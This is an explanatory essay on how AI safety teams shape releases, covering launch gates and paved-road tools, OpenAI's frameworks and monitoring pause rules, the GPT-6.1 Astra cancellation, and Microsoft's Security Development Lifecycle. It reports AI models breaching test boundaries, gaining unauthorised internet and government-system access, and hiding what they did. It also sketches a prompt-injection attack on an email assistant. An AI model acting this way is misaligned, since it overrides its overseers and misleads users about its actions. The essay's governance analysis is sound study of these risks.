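# Gatekeeping and enabling: how an AI safety team gains influence over what ships

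## Two ways a safety team can affect what an AI company ships

An AI safety team works to find and reduce the harm that its company's AI systems could do. Its members test models for dangerous abilities, study misuse and design protections. Product teams do most of the work of building and releasing models and features, and their managers judge them on how good those products are and how many people use them. So a safety team has to get its results largely through colleagues who have other priorities.

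An AI safety team can influence what its company ships by gatekeeping or by enabling. Gatekeeping means reviewing planned launches and, if the team has the power, stopping those it considers too dangerous. Enabling means building things that make a safe launch easier or faster, such as a ready-made test or a component with built-in protections. A launch can be any release of a model, a feature or a change, whether to the public or only to the company's own staff. The same team can do both, though they require different skills and, to some extent, different relationships with the product teams.

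### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the maker of ChatGPT put out in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Each of those crossings is a gate, a point that a launch may not pass until someone outside the product team has reviewed it. (Whether the reviewers at a given company really do sit outside is worth checking.)

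During research, the company trains the model, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Customers can't use the model yet, but the safety team already has work to do. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of models getting into real organisations during evaluations. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says more generally that risks now emerge during development.

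A safety team can act at this stage by setting conditions for a training run, building the monitors that watch it, or getting someone to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning while staff strengthened the research environments. It also describes a standing rule for alarms. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to run. EconoTimes reports a further halt from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

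Next the company lets its own employees use the model, with access to the internet and company systems. This is also a launch, even if nobody outside hears about it. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can catch unsafe actions. A safety team might also limit which systems the model can reach or which staff get it first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, gives a reason to take this step seriously: the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, but outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces, before public release.

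Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI runs further safety tests, reviews the alerts from internal use, and has outside parties test its most capable models. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level unless further protections reduce that risk. The work continues after release, partly because earlier tests can miss things. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later draw out more. For some hazards, such as political influence campaigns, it expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Each feature that product teams add to a model months after it passed its own review is also a launch.

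### Veto, advice, default, tool

A reviewer at a gate may have a veto, which is the power to stop a launch, or may only give advice. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has something close to a veto, because it can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, has the weaker power to advise. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it recommends to the company's leadership whether a model is safe enough to deploy, and leadership can reject the recommendation. An adviser who is overruled can escalate the disagreement to a more senior decision-maker, but the launch goes ahead unless that person steps in.

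Defaults and tools let a safety team influence a product without having to approve its release. A default is what happens when a product team makes no choice. In *Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix*, an episode of the podcast The Secure Developer, the head of Netflix's security team described Repokid, a program that removes any cloud permission an application has not been using, so developers get the safer setting without doing anything. A tool does a job that the product team would otherwise do itself. For example, Netflix's Lemur obtains and renews the certificates that encrypted connections depend on.

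Chan's *Security for High Velocity Engineering* uses a traffic analogy to contrast gates with guardrails. A gate stops the car for inspection, while a guardrail keeps a moving car from leaving the road. Chan also describes a "paved road", a term now standard among security engineers for a supported set of tools and defaults that is safe as built and easier to use than the alternatives. Chan argues that the paved road has to be optional, because a compulsory one is just a requirement.

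### The same feature, handled twice

Suppose a product team wants to let the company's assistant send email from a user's account. One danger is that an attacker emails the user a message containing instructions for the assistant, and the assistant follows them when it reads the inbox, forwarding private mail to the attacker.

At a company that relies on a gate, the product team builds the feature, files a review request and waits. Two weeks before the launch date, a safety reviewer tests the assistant with planted instructions, finds that it obeys about one in ten, and withholds approval until the team makes the assistant ask the user before writing to any new address. The product team redesigns the screen, misses its date and ships a safer feature. If the reviewer could only have advised, the product team could have shipped on time without the change, even with the same finding.

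At a company with a paved road, the safety team has already built a component for sending email. It prompts the user to confirm each new recipient, caps the number of messages per hour, keeps a log, and comes with a set of planted-instruction attacks that run automatically whenever a developer changes the code. The product team adopts it because writing its own would take a month. The feature ships on time with the same confirmation step, and the safety team doesn't have to refuse anything.

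This second version is more pleasant, but it depends on the safety team having foreseen the hazard. If the product team next wants the assistant to chase unpaid invoices while the user is asleep, a confirmation step would defeat the purpose. The product team then leaves the paved road, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Chan's analogy in The Secure Developer is the self-service checkout, where shoppers scan their own groceries but have to talk to a person to buy alcohol or cigarettes. To run an AI company that way, someone must sort launches into risk tiers, with the same depth of review for every launch in a tier, and notice when a risky launch has been put in a low-risk tier.

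### What counts as influence

Influence means a change in what ships or in how it ships. The safety team had about the same influence in both versions of the email story, because in each one users got a confirmation step they would otherwise have lacked. The amount of friction along the way is a drawback, but it is a poor measure of the team's effect.

Much of what feels like influence from the inside doesn't meet this definition. *Security Mismatch*, a column by Phil Vachon, a security lead at Bloomberg, describes a scene that many engineers will recognise. Reviewers hand over a late, unprioritised list of problems. The product manager asks whether the security team is actually stopping the release, gets no clear answer, and tells the product team to ship it. The product team consulted the reviewers but shipped what it would have shipped without them. A team's size doesn't establish its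 influence either, since two hundred people whose findings end up as unread tickets have less influence than one engineer who sets a default.

Changes to how a product ships are easier to overlook than refusals to ship it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a large change. In September 2026 the company judged that its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it required stronger safeguards for the release. Critical means roughly that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet safety standards. Both accounts come from the company itself. They show that safety concerns altered a release, but not that the safety team altered it. Executives had just been through the July incident and might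 have made the same decisions without much prompting.

The problem of knowing what would have happened anyway also applies to a reviewer who approves every launch. That reviewer may have no influence, or so much that product teams fix everything before they ask for approval. Influence is also not always beneficial, since delaying a harmless feature by a month for no good reason changes what ships too.

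### The "department of no"

Gatekeeping has a bad reputation in corporate life. A security office known for late refusals is called the "department of no", and colleagues learn to avoid it. Gips (2024), in *Learning to say "no" in your security career*, treats this reputation as common knowledge in the trade.

Much of the damage comes from late review. ISACA's *What smart business leaders do when cybersecurity blocks progress* describes a meeting about a promising AI project that goes well until somebody asks whether security has signed off, and people start groaning. The security staff may be as unhappy about the timing as anyone. Eubanks (2017), in *KNOW before NO*, writes of security teams that learn about a high-profile project when it is about to launch. At that point a reviewer can do little except refuse, which is when refusal is most disruptive. The next product team then has a reason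 to mention its plans even later. tl;dr sec's *Don’t Security Engineer Asymmetric Workloads* describes the eventual result, in which people at a company learn to work around its security staff and the company carries more risk. A bypass means getting a launch out without the review it should have had, by evasion, mislabelling or delay.

Venture in Security's *Security is not the department of "No"* disputes this picture, arguing that in most companies security is the department that gets told no. Its staff can block a browser extension or a login to a live system because such refusals barely affect the business. When a launch date or revenue target is at stake, they can only advise. They scan for problems, file tickets and hope the problems get fixed. The essay allows for exceptions, chiefly cryptocurrency exchanges, where a breach could put the company out of business, and heavily regulated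 industries such as healthcare.

These are all practitioners' opinions, and none includes data on how often security teams refuse launches or how often product teams avoid review. The opinions can be reconciled, because a team that can refuse only small things may refuse many of them and become known for refusing without having much power. It is less clear whether AI companies are among the exceptions. The halts of 2026 suggest that OpenAI, at least, now considers some safety failures serious enough to stop work, although pausing a training run is a different sacrifice from pulling a product that customers expect next week.

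The usual advice to a team with this reputation is to become useful, but there are decent reasons to fear that a useful team loses the freedom to refuse. The people who built the email component will sooner or later have to judge a launch that relies on it, which is self-review, or judging work one helped to make. They also need product teams to keep adopting what they build, and a refusal reduces goodwill. Both pressures can weaken independence, the ability to reach and report an unwelcome judgement without the judged party controlling one's pay, budget, information or job. On the other hand, a safety team that engineers like working with will hear about the overnight invoices in the week somebody thinks of them, when changing the plan takes an afternoon. Its refusals may also be taken more seriously because they are rarer. Whether the team stays free to refuse probably depends largely on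 the safeguards around it, such as who sets its pay.

### How far other professions are a guide

In-house lawyers, security engineers and the integrity teams of social-media companies (the staff who work against abuse and misinformation on a platform) have all faced the question of how to influence what ships, and for longer than AI safety teams have. They are fair comparisons because their employers also pay them to judge the work of colleagues rewarded for shipping. Security engineering is the closest comparison, and IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* draws on its methods for AI, including assigning safety tasks to every stage of development.

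The comparison is weaker when it comes to hazards. A security engineer who finds a flaw can usually reproduce it, patch it and check that the patch holds. Methods for measuring whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its makers intend, are far less settled. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. One difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The hazards are also newer. Aviation and nuclear power have safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI wants something similar before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds new complexity that makes the same rigour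 hard to reach.

Finally, some of the harm may be impossible to undo. A social network can reverse a bad change to its feed the same afternoon, even if the damage already done remains, but a company cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after publishing them. Lessons about paved roads therefore apply best to hazards that already have a fix. At Netflix, Chan held off telling developers about passwords left in their code until the security team had built a supported place to keep them. That order was reasonable for a streaming service, but a safety team that found a model giving real help with a biological weapon would have to object before it had an alternative to offer.

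## Finding out who can stop a release

When a safety team finds a serious danger and has no fix ready, it needs someone who can stop the launch. Job titles are a poor guide to who has that authority. A head of safety may run every test but have no say over the release date, and the executive who approves the launch may never read the results.

The way to find out is to follow a launch through the company and ask the same questions at every gate.

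| Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|
| Which launches need a review, and who settles doubtful cases? | The scope section of the company's safety framework; the internal launch checklist |
| Who recommends? | The framework's section on governance; the review committee's charter and list of members |
| Who decides? | The same section; the signed approval for a recent launch |
| Who can overrule that person? | The charter of the board committee that oversees safety |
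| Who has to hear about the decision? | The framework's reporting rules; the policy on raising concerns; the law |
| What happens if nobody answers? | On-call rules; the settings of the software that releases a model |

The last question gets the least attention. If a reviewer is ill or overloaded, the launch either waits or goes ahead, and many companies don't know which until it happens.

Written answers also need checking against what happened, because people can ignore a rule. Microsoft did so when it ran an early test of GPT-4 without a joint safety board's approval. A good check is to ask about the last launch that reviewers opposed: who heard the objection, what that person decided, and how long it took. If nobody can remember such a launch, the written veto has probably never been tested.

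### OpenAI's rules for releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) answers most of these questions. It covers the most severe risks, meaning those that could cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rules described here date from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so a newer version may replace them.

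The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, who makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. The group's position is fairly weak because leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without waiting for its advice. In the framework's words, the group cannot "filibuster", so a launch can go ahead if the group is slow to answer.

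When it is unclear whether a launch falls under the framework, the group itself decides. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and it can ask for deeper tests. Its power over scope matters more than it may seem, because a launch outside the framework never receives a recommendation.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. An employee who suspects that leadership overrode the group could then compare the recommendation with what shipped.

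A high danger rating doesn't stop a release by itself. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its Critical rating. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the release then depends on whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

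### Training and internal use

OpenAI's gate only partly covers internal use. The 2025 framework applies to an AI agent used only by employees if the agent is a substantial advance in capability. A model rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated High for biology needs tight security during development, but it needs protections against misuse only before outsiders get access. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

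OpenAI has proposed a much stronger role for its head of safety in decisions about training runs. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes guidelines that the company published in late September. Under these guidelines, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review a training run, and each should be able to veto it. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had begun to put the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

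Under the guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it in time. The August rule relied more on people, giving them 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that the monitors may take up to 30 minutes to send the alert, so a run could continue for about an hour before anyone had to pause it.

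Together, these documents let OpenAI's head of safety veto a training run but only advise on a release. This makes some sense, because a paused run can resume the next day and no customer is waiting for it. But a safety head who can't stop a release has to persuade someone who can, each time, with a launch date already set.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that ignores its own published procedure may now be breaking the law.

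It matters which document the law applies to. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as the one that satisfies the California act. It also summarises how the company meets the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets its threshold for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

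The legal document gives little detail about who decides. OpenAI refers readers who want to know how it approves a release to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that makes the chief executive the decision-maker. A lawyer would have to judge whether that reference makes the appendix binding. The company commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might stop holding. An investigator could ask for that record. This framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

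### Three other ways to divide the decision

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft each published a framework in 2025, and each assigned the release decision differently. Companies revise these documents often, so the versions described here illustrate the options but may be out of date.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether to release a model. The officer's job was to make sure the company followed the policy, which included approving some training decisions. Before going ahead with a release, the two had to inform the board and a separate trust that helps choose the board's members. The officer's role was more than advisory, but the arrangement leaves open what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

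Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that reached a listed level of dangerous capability could not go to general release until a corporate governance body found its safety case adequate. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. How much power safety staff have under such a rule depends on who sits on the body.

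Microsoft's February 2025 framework was closer to OpenAI's. The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, received a recommendation and made the final decision. Their approval came before deployment, so a safety team at the company would want to ask whether a trial among employees counts as deployment.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision that day in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

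Researchers raised concerns during internal testing because the model had become more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more prone to overstepping its authority. It didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These faults are more dangerous together, since a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model has concealed.

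Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the company's explanation, saying that the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for describing its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Jain also said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as at release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Stanciuc reports no test scores, so it is hard to tell how far short the model fell.

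News organisations disagreed about whether this was a cancellation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Zeff reported that OpenAI would drop the release and work on the safety of future models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, helps reconcile these accounts by reporting that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. OpenAI therefore gave up a finished version but kept most of the expensive work behind it.

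Researchers raised the problem and Jain explained the outcome, but neither Beaumont nor Stanciuc says who made the decision. They also don't report whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation or the board took part. Under the 2025 framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he had designated. Jain may have been that person, or may have persuaded executives who could have refused.

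Executives also had their own reasons to be cautious. The September halt in training was already under way, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But OpenAI was about to open its annual developer conference, which made it an awkward time to lose a new model.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Altman wanted this release, so its cancellation doesn't settle whether the safety staff could stop one he did want.

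### Should the company be the one to decide?

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but finds it alarming that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A company earns more when it has the best model on the market, and some users responded to the news by promising to move to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving well, a competitor may take advantage of the delay, and companies that are behind have a strong incentive to rush. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI has earned this trust. It had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson proposes a regulatory system in which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

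OpenAI's framework partly supports the worry about competition. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. To do so, it must conclude that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the other developer. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the first.

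Some people suspected that OpenAI had cancelled the model to make its technology sound impressive. Jackson considers this unlikely, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

With a government veto, companies would still need a good internal process, because someone inside has to notice the problem first and many of the risks arise before there is a release for a regulator to review. But Jackson is right that an internal veto can't solve the incentive problem, since everyone who might hold it works for the company that would lose the sale. Government testers can already find problems, but they can't prevent them. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

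### What happened to the Preparedness team

The people who prepare the evidence also affect the decision, even if they have no formal part in it. At OpenAI, much of that work fell to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face.

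In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) summarises the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin's own concern was that no single team now had the whole picture.

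OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin added this response the next day and acknowledged that the publication should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point.

In both accounts, senior people handle separate subjects, but the accounts differ over whether those people still make up a team. OpenAI could answer Constantin's concern by pointing out that Jain sees all of their work. Whether that is enough depends on details missing from both accounts, such as who combines the findings when a model is moderately worrying in several areas, and whether that person has time to do it properly. OpenAI's legal framework, published two months before the change, lists a Head of Preparedness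 separately from the Head of Safety Systems, Jain's role. The spokesperson's published statement doesn't mention anyone as Head of Preparedness.

The reorganisation formally left the power to decide with the chief executive, but it may have changed what information the chief executive receives. A safety team mapping who can stop a release at its own company should therefore find out who writes the report that the decision-maker reads, and redo the map after every reorganisation.

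### Would a veto for the safety head help?

The case for giving the head of safety a veto is that advice is easiest to ignore when following it would be expensive. An adviser who wins many small arguments may still lose the one about the company's most important model. Even before anyone used it, a veto would also give product teams a reason to ask early what the head of safety was likely to refuse.

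The main reply is that executives who know a post comes with the power to stop their flagship product will choose its holder carefully, and may prefer someone agreeable. The realistic choice is then between a cautious expert who can only persuade and a less demanding person who can block a release. The expert may achieve more, because someone who doesn't notice a danger won't use a veto to stop it.

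A sharp critic without a veto can stop more dangerous launches than a milder appointee with one, if leadership listens often enough. Suppose ten dangerous launches come up for review. The critic notices eight and persuades leadership to stop four of them. The appointee notices three and vetoes all three. In this example, the critic stops more launches as long as leadership listens more than three times in eight. But that average can mislead, because leadership may listen about minor features and overrule the critic on the one launch that could do severe harm.

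The reply is a sound warning but a weaker reason to withhold the veto. Executives can already favour agreeable people for advisory posts, and at OpenAI they choose every member of the Safety Advisory Group and can decline to renew them after a year. Withholding the veto reduces the temptation to appoint someone mild but doesn't remove it. The more direct remedy is to change who makes the appointment. For instance, the board's safety committee could choose the veto-holder and approve any dismissal, though this works only if the directors are willing to annoy the chief executive.

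Another remedy, suggested by OpenAI's plan for training runs, is to give several people a veto each. A company that wanted no refusals would have to fill all of those posts with compliant people, and it presumably chooses a chief scientist mainly for qualities other than compliance. But the head of research and the chief scientist both have reasons to want the run to continue, so the safety head may still be the only one likely to object.

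## Running a release gate: Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Someone who can stop a release also needs a review process that finds problems early enough to fix them. In the early 2000s Microsoft built one for software security, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and described it in enough detail for others to copy.

### Two worms and a memo

In 2001 Code Red and Nimda, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next), hit Microsoft products. Some customers began to reconsider using Microsoft's web server. The company already had a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, that trained product teams and helped them review their designs and code. In staff recollections that Microsoft published in 2022, Michael Howard, one of the group's engineers, said that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". He and a colleague kept answering the same questions,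 so they wrote a book.

Late in 2001 the team behind .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, stopped development to train its engineers and look for flaws. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then the company's chief software architect, and gave him the book. On January 15, 2002, Gates emailed every employee a memo titled "Trustworthy computing". He wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security.

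The Register suspected that Gates's initiative was a publicity exercise, because his example of good work was a fix to the Outlook email program that Microsoft had produced only after years of public embarrassment. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the top of the company.

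Microsoft then spent enough on security to rebut the charge that it only wanted publicity. Steve Lipner, its director of security assurance, described the effort in an interview on DevX. In the last week of January, about four trainers taught 8,500 people, everyone who contributed to Windows, how to write secure code. From February 1 until the end of March, all of them stopped their normal work for a "security push". They worked out how attackers might get in, reviewed code, attacked their own software and looked for features they could switch off. Microsoft used a database to ensure that a named developer signed off every file in Windows. Sample code got top priority because customers would copy it into their own programs, even though it doesn't run as part of Windows. The teams behind Office, SQL Server (a database), Exchange (an email server) and other products then stopped for one to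 two months each.

Howard told Network World Fusion that security problems had delayed products such as Windows Server 2003 by nine months. CRN's *Microsoft: New Launches Evidence Of Security Commitment* reported that the security work also put the next version of SQL Server on hold. No security team could have ordered these delays by itself. The work did not bring immediate relief. The SQL Slammer worm struck four days after Microsoft released the update that would have stopped it, and many customers presumably hadn't installed the update yet.

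### From the first plan to the last test

A company can't halt all its work before every release. Microsoft therefore spread the activities of the push throughout development, and its senior leaders approved the resulting process in 2004. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains each phase.

The SDL was becoming compulsory for any software that would handle personal information, run inside an organisation or connect to a network. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reports Howard's estimate that this covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. The paper's example of an exempt product is a game for very young children. Because there were only two risk tiers and the higher one was defined so broadly, product teams had little room to argue that their launch was exempt.

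During planning, the product team asks the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stays with the product until release, comments on the plans, says which security milestones the team must meet, and warns its managers if the work is falling behind. The adviser also makes sure that the security team sets aside enough people to keep up with the product's schedule. This is easy to neglect, and without enough reviewers, products have to wait for review.

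Threat modelling comes next, while the design can still change. For each component, engineers list what needs protecting, such as customers' passwords, and every interface through which someone could reach it. They consider what an attacker could do at each interface, how likely that is, and what would prevent it. The countermeasure may be a new feature, such as encryption, or a note that this part of the code has to work correctly. Developers then know where to be most careful, and testers know what to attack. The product team also records how much of the program it exposes to outsiders, and has to question every increase.

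As developers write the code, scanning tools check it for known kinds of mistake. Other tools "fuzz" the program, feeding it malformed input to see whether it breaks. Howard explains in *How Do They Do It?* that engineers had to fix the security flaws that two of the scanning tools flagged, and could not use certain error-prone functions in new code. They also had to compile some programs with an option that detects a common memory error while the program runs. People still reviewed code by hand because the tools missed some flaws.

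Once the product is functionally complete and outside users are trying it, the product team holds its own security push. The timing was accidental at first, since Windows Server 2003 had reached that stage in early 2002. Microsoft kept it because a late push lets engineers examine the finished version, including old code unchanged in this release. Every file gets a priority and an owner, and the push can't end until the team has reviewed all the top-priority code.

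### The Final Security Review

The central security team ran a Final Security Review with help from the product team. The review took place two to six months before the software was finished, which left time to make changes. The code had to be stable by then so that the reviewers saw roughly what customers would get.

The product team first filled in a questionnaire. Howard's sample questions include whether any of the code runs with the operating system's own privileges and, if so, why. A reviewer then interviewed the team. The reviewers also re-examined bugs that the team had decided not to fix or had reclassified as unrelated to security. This was sensible, since a team with a deadline has an incentive to decide that a bug is harmless. They checked the product for flaws recently found in similar software, including competitors' products. For a major version they added penetration testing,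 in which specialists try to break in, and sometimes hired outsiders to do it.

The review was meant to show the product team and top management how well the software was likely to withstand attack. Lipner and Howard stress that it was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and they recognized that it couldn't find every remaining flaw.

If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to return to the phase that should have prevented them and deal with the cause, for example by improving its training or tools, as well as fixing the flaws. Suppose reviewers find six similar memory errors in the code that opens image files. If the product team fixes only those six, it will probably ship the product with more of them. Under the SDL, it would also find out why its scanning tools had missed all six and test the rest of the image code again.

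It is less clear who could stop a release. Products covered by the SDL had to undergo the review, but that didn't necessarily give the reviewers a veto. Howard writes that the review ended in a decision to release the software or rework parts of it, but he doesn't say who decided. Since the findings went to top management, executives probably settled the serious disputes. Gates and the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, were known to support the SDL, so a product manager would have been unwise to count on them to overrule the reviewers. Among other effects, the review significantly influenced which features Windows Server 2003 switched on by default.

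This arrangement involved some self-review, because the team that supplied the advisers also judged the results. Advisers were meant to help product teams solve their own problems rather than solve them for the teams, which partly protected the review. A reviewer was then less likely to be judging a colleague's design, though the adviser might still have recommended it.

AI companies would find the timetable harder to copy than the sequence. A review two to six months before completion suits software that takes years to build, but a product team may add a feature to an existing model in a few weeks. The adviser and the automated checks then have to catch more problems before the final review, because reviewers can't send much back at that point without missing the release date.

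### Mostly help, with a check at the end

Lipner and Howard list six responsibilities of the central security team: conducting the Final Security Review, maintaining the process, training engineers, providing advisers, answering technical questions and investigating flaws reported after release. Most of the team's work was therefore enabling. The review gave product teams a reason to accept the help and showed whether they had used it.

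Microsoft kept the security team small compared with its engineering workforce so that product teams would remain responsible for their own security. To make this work, the security team relied heavily on automation. Howard explains in *Trustworthy Computing* that by 2007, anyone who proposed an addition to the SDL also had to propose a way to automate it. This is a good rule for any safety team, since a reviewer can spend an afternoon inventing a requirement that takes hundreds of engineers a day each to meet. The tools were mandatory, unlike Netflix's paved road, though Lipner says in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company tried to avoid "needless mandates".

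The security team agreed that threat modelling was the most important part of the SDL. Bug counts make it look less useful than it is because they don't include the flaws it prevents. But this ranking rests on the opinions of the people who ran the process, as Lipner and Howard acknowledge. By 2007 Howard had stopped ranking the parts and, when asked which mattered most, answered "everything".

The team was equally firm that penetration testing is not how a company achieves security. A test just before release finds far fewer flaws than threat modelling, code review and automated testing do over the life of a project. It can show whether that earlier work succeeded, since finding many flaws so late means the earlier phases failed.

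The nearest equivalent at an AI company is red-teaming before release, when testers try to make a finished model misbehave. If they succeed often, the same reasoning suggests changing how the company trains the model or what it lets the model access, rather than blocking the prompts that worked. This is hard because AI developers don't always know which earlier step caused the behaviour.

### Did it make the software safer?

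Microsoft's main evidence was the number of security bulletins it published to announce fixes for flaws in released software. Naraine gives the Windows totals from Lipner and Howard's paper for the first year after each product's release. Gates gave figures for shorter periods in a March 2004 email, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (2004) and in a blog post hosted by Microsoft.

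| Comparison | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, first year | 62 | 24 | Naraine |
| The same two products, first 320 days | 40 | 9 | Redmond Channel Partner |
| SQL Server 2000, 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | Microsoft |

Gates counted one bulletin for Exchange 2000 after the service pack that followed its security push. Lipner and Howard charted SQL Server over 24 months and Exchange over 18, both longer periods than Gates used, so his figures for those products are not the ones in their paper.

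The two Windows comparisons are hard to reconcile because they imply that Windows Server 2003 went from 9 bulletins to 24 in about six weeks, after taking more than ten months to reach 9. Microsoft probably used different counting rules for the two comparisons. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and in an interview published by Microsoft (2005), Howard described a 63% drop in "vulnerabilities" over the same year, close to the 61% drop from 62 to 24. Both comparisons show a large drop, but its size depends on what Microsoft counted.

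This evidence has larger problems. Microsoft was measuring itself, and it assigned severity ratings to the Windows 2000 bulletins after the fact. The samples were small, and Microsoft had no similar product built in the same years without the SDL to serve as a control. Service packs bundle earlier fixes, so bulletins for SQL Server might have declined somewhat anyway. Lipner and Howard called it premature to claim conclusively that the SDL worked, though they found the early results encouraging. In his magazine article later that year, Howard answered the same question with a "resounding Yes" and said the SDL cut security defects by 50 to 60 percent, but he didn't give the data behind the figure.

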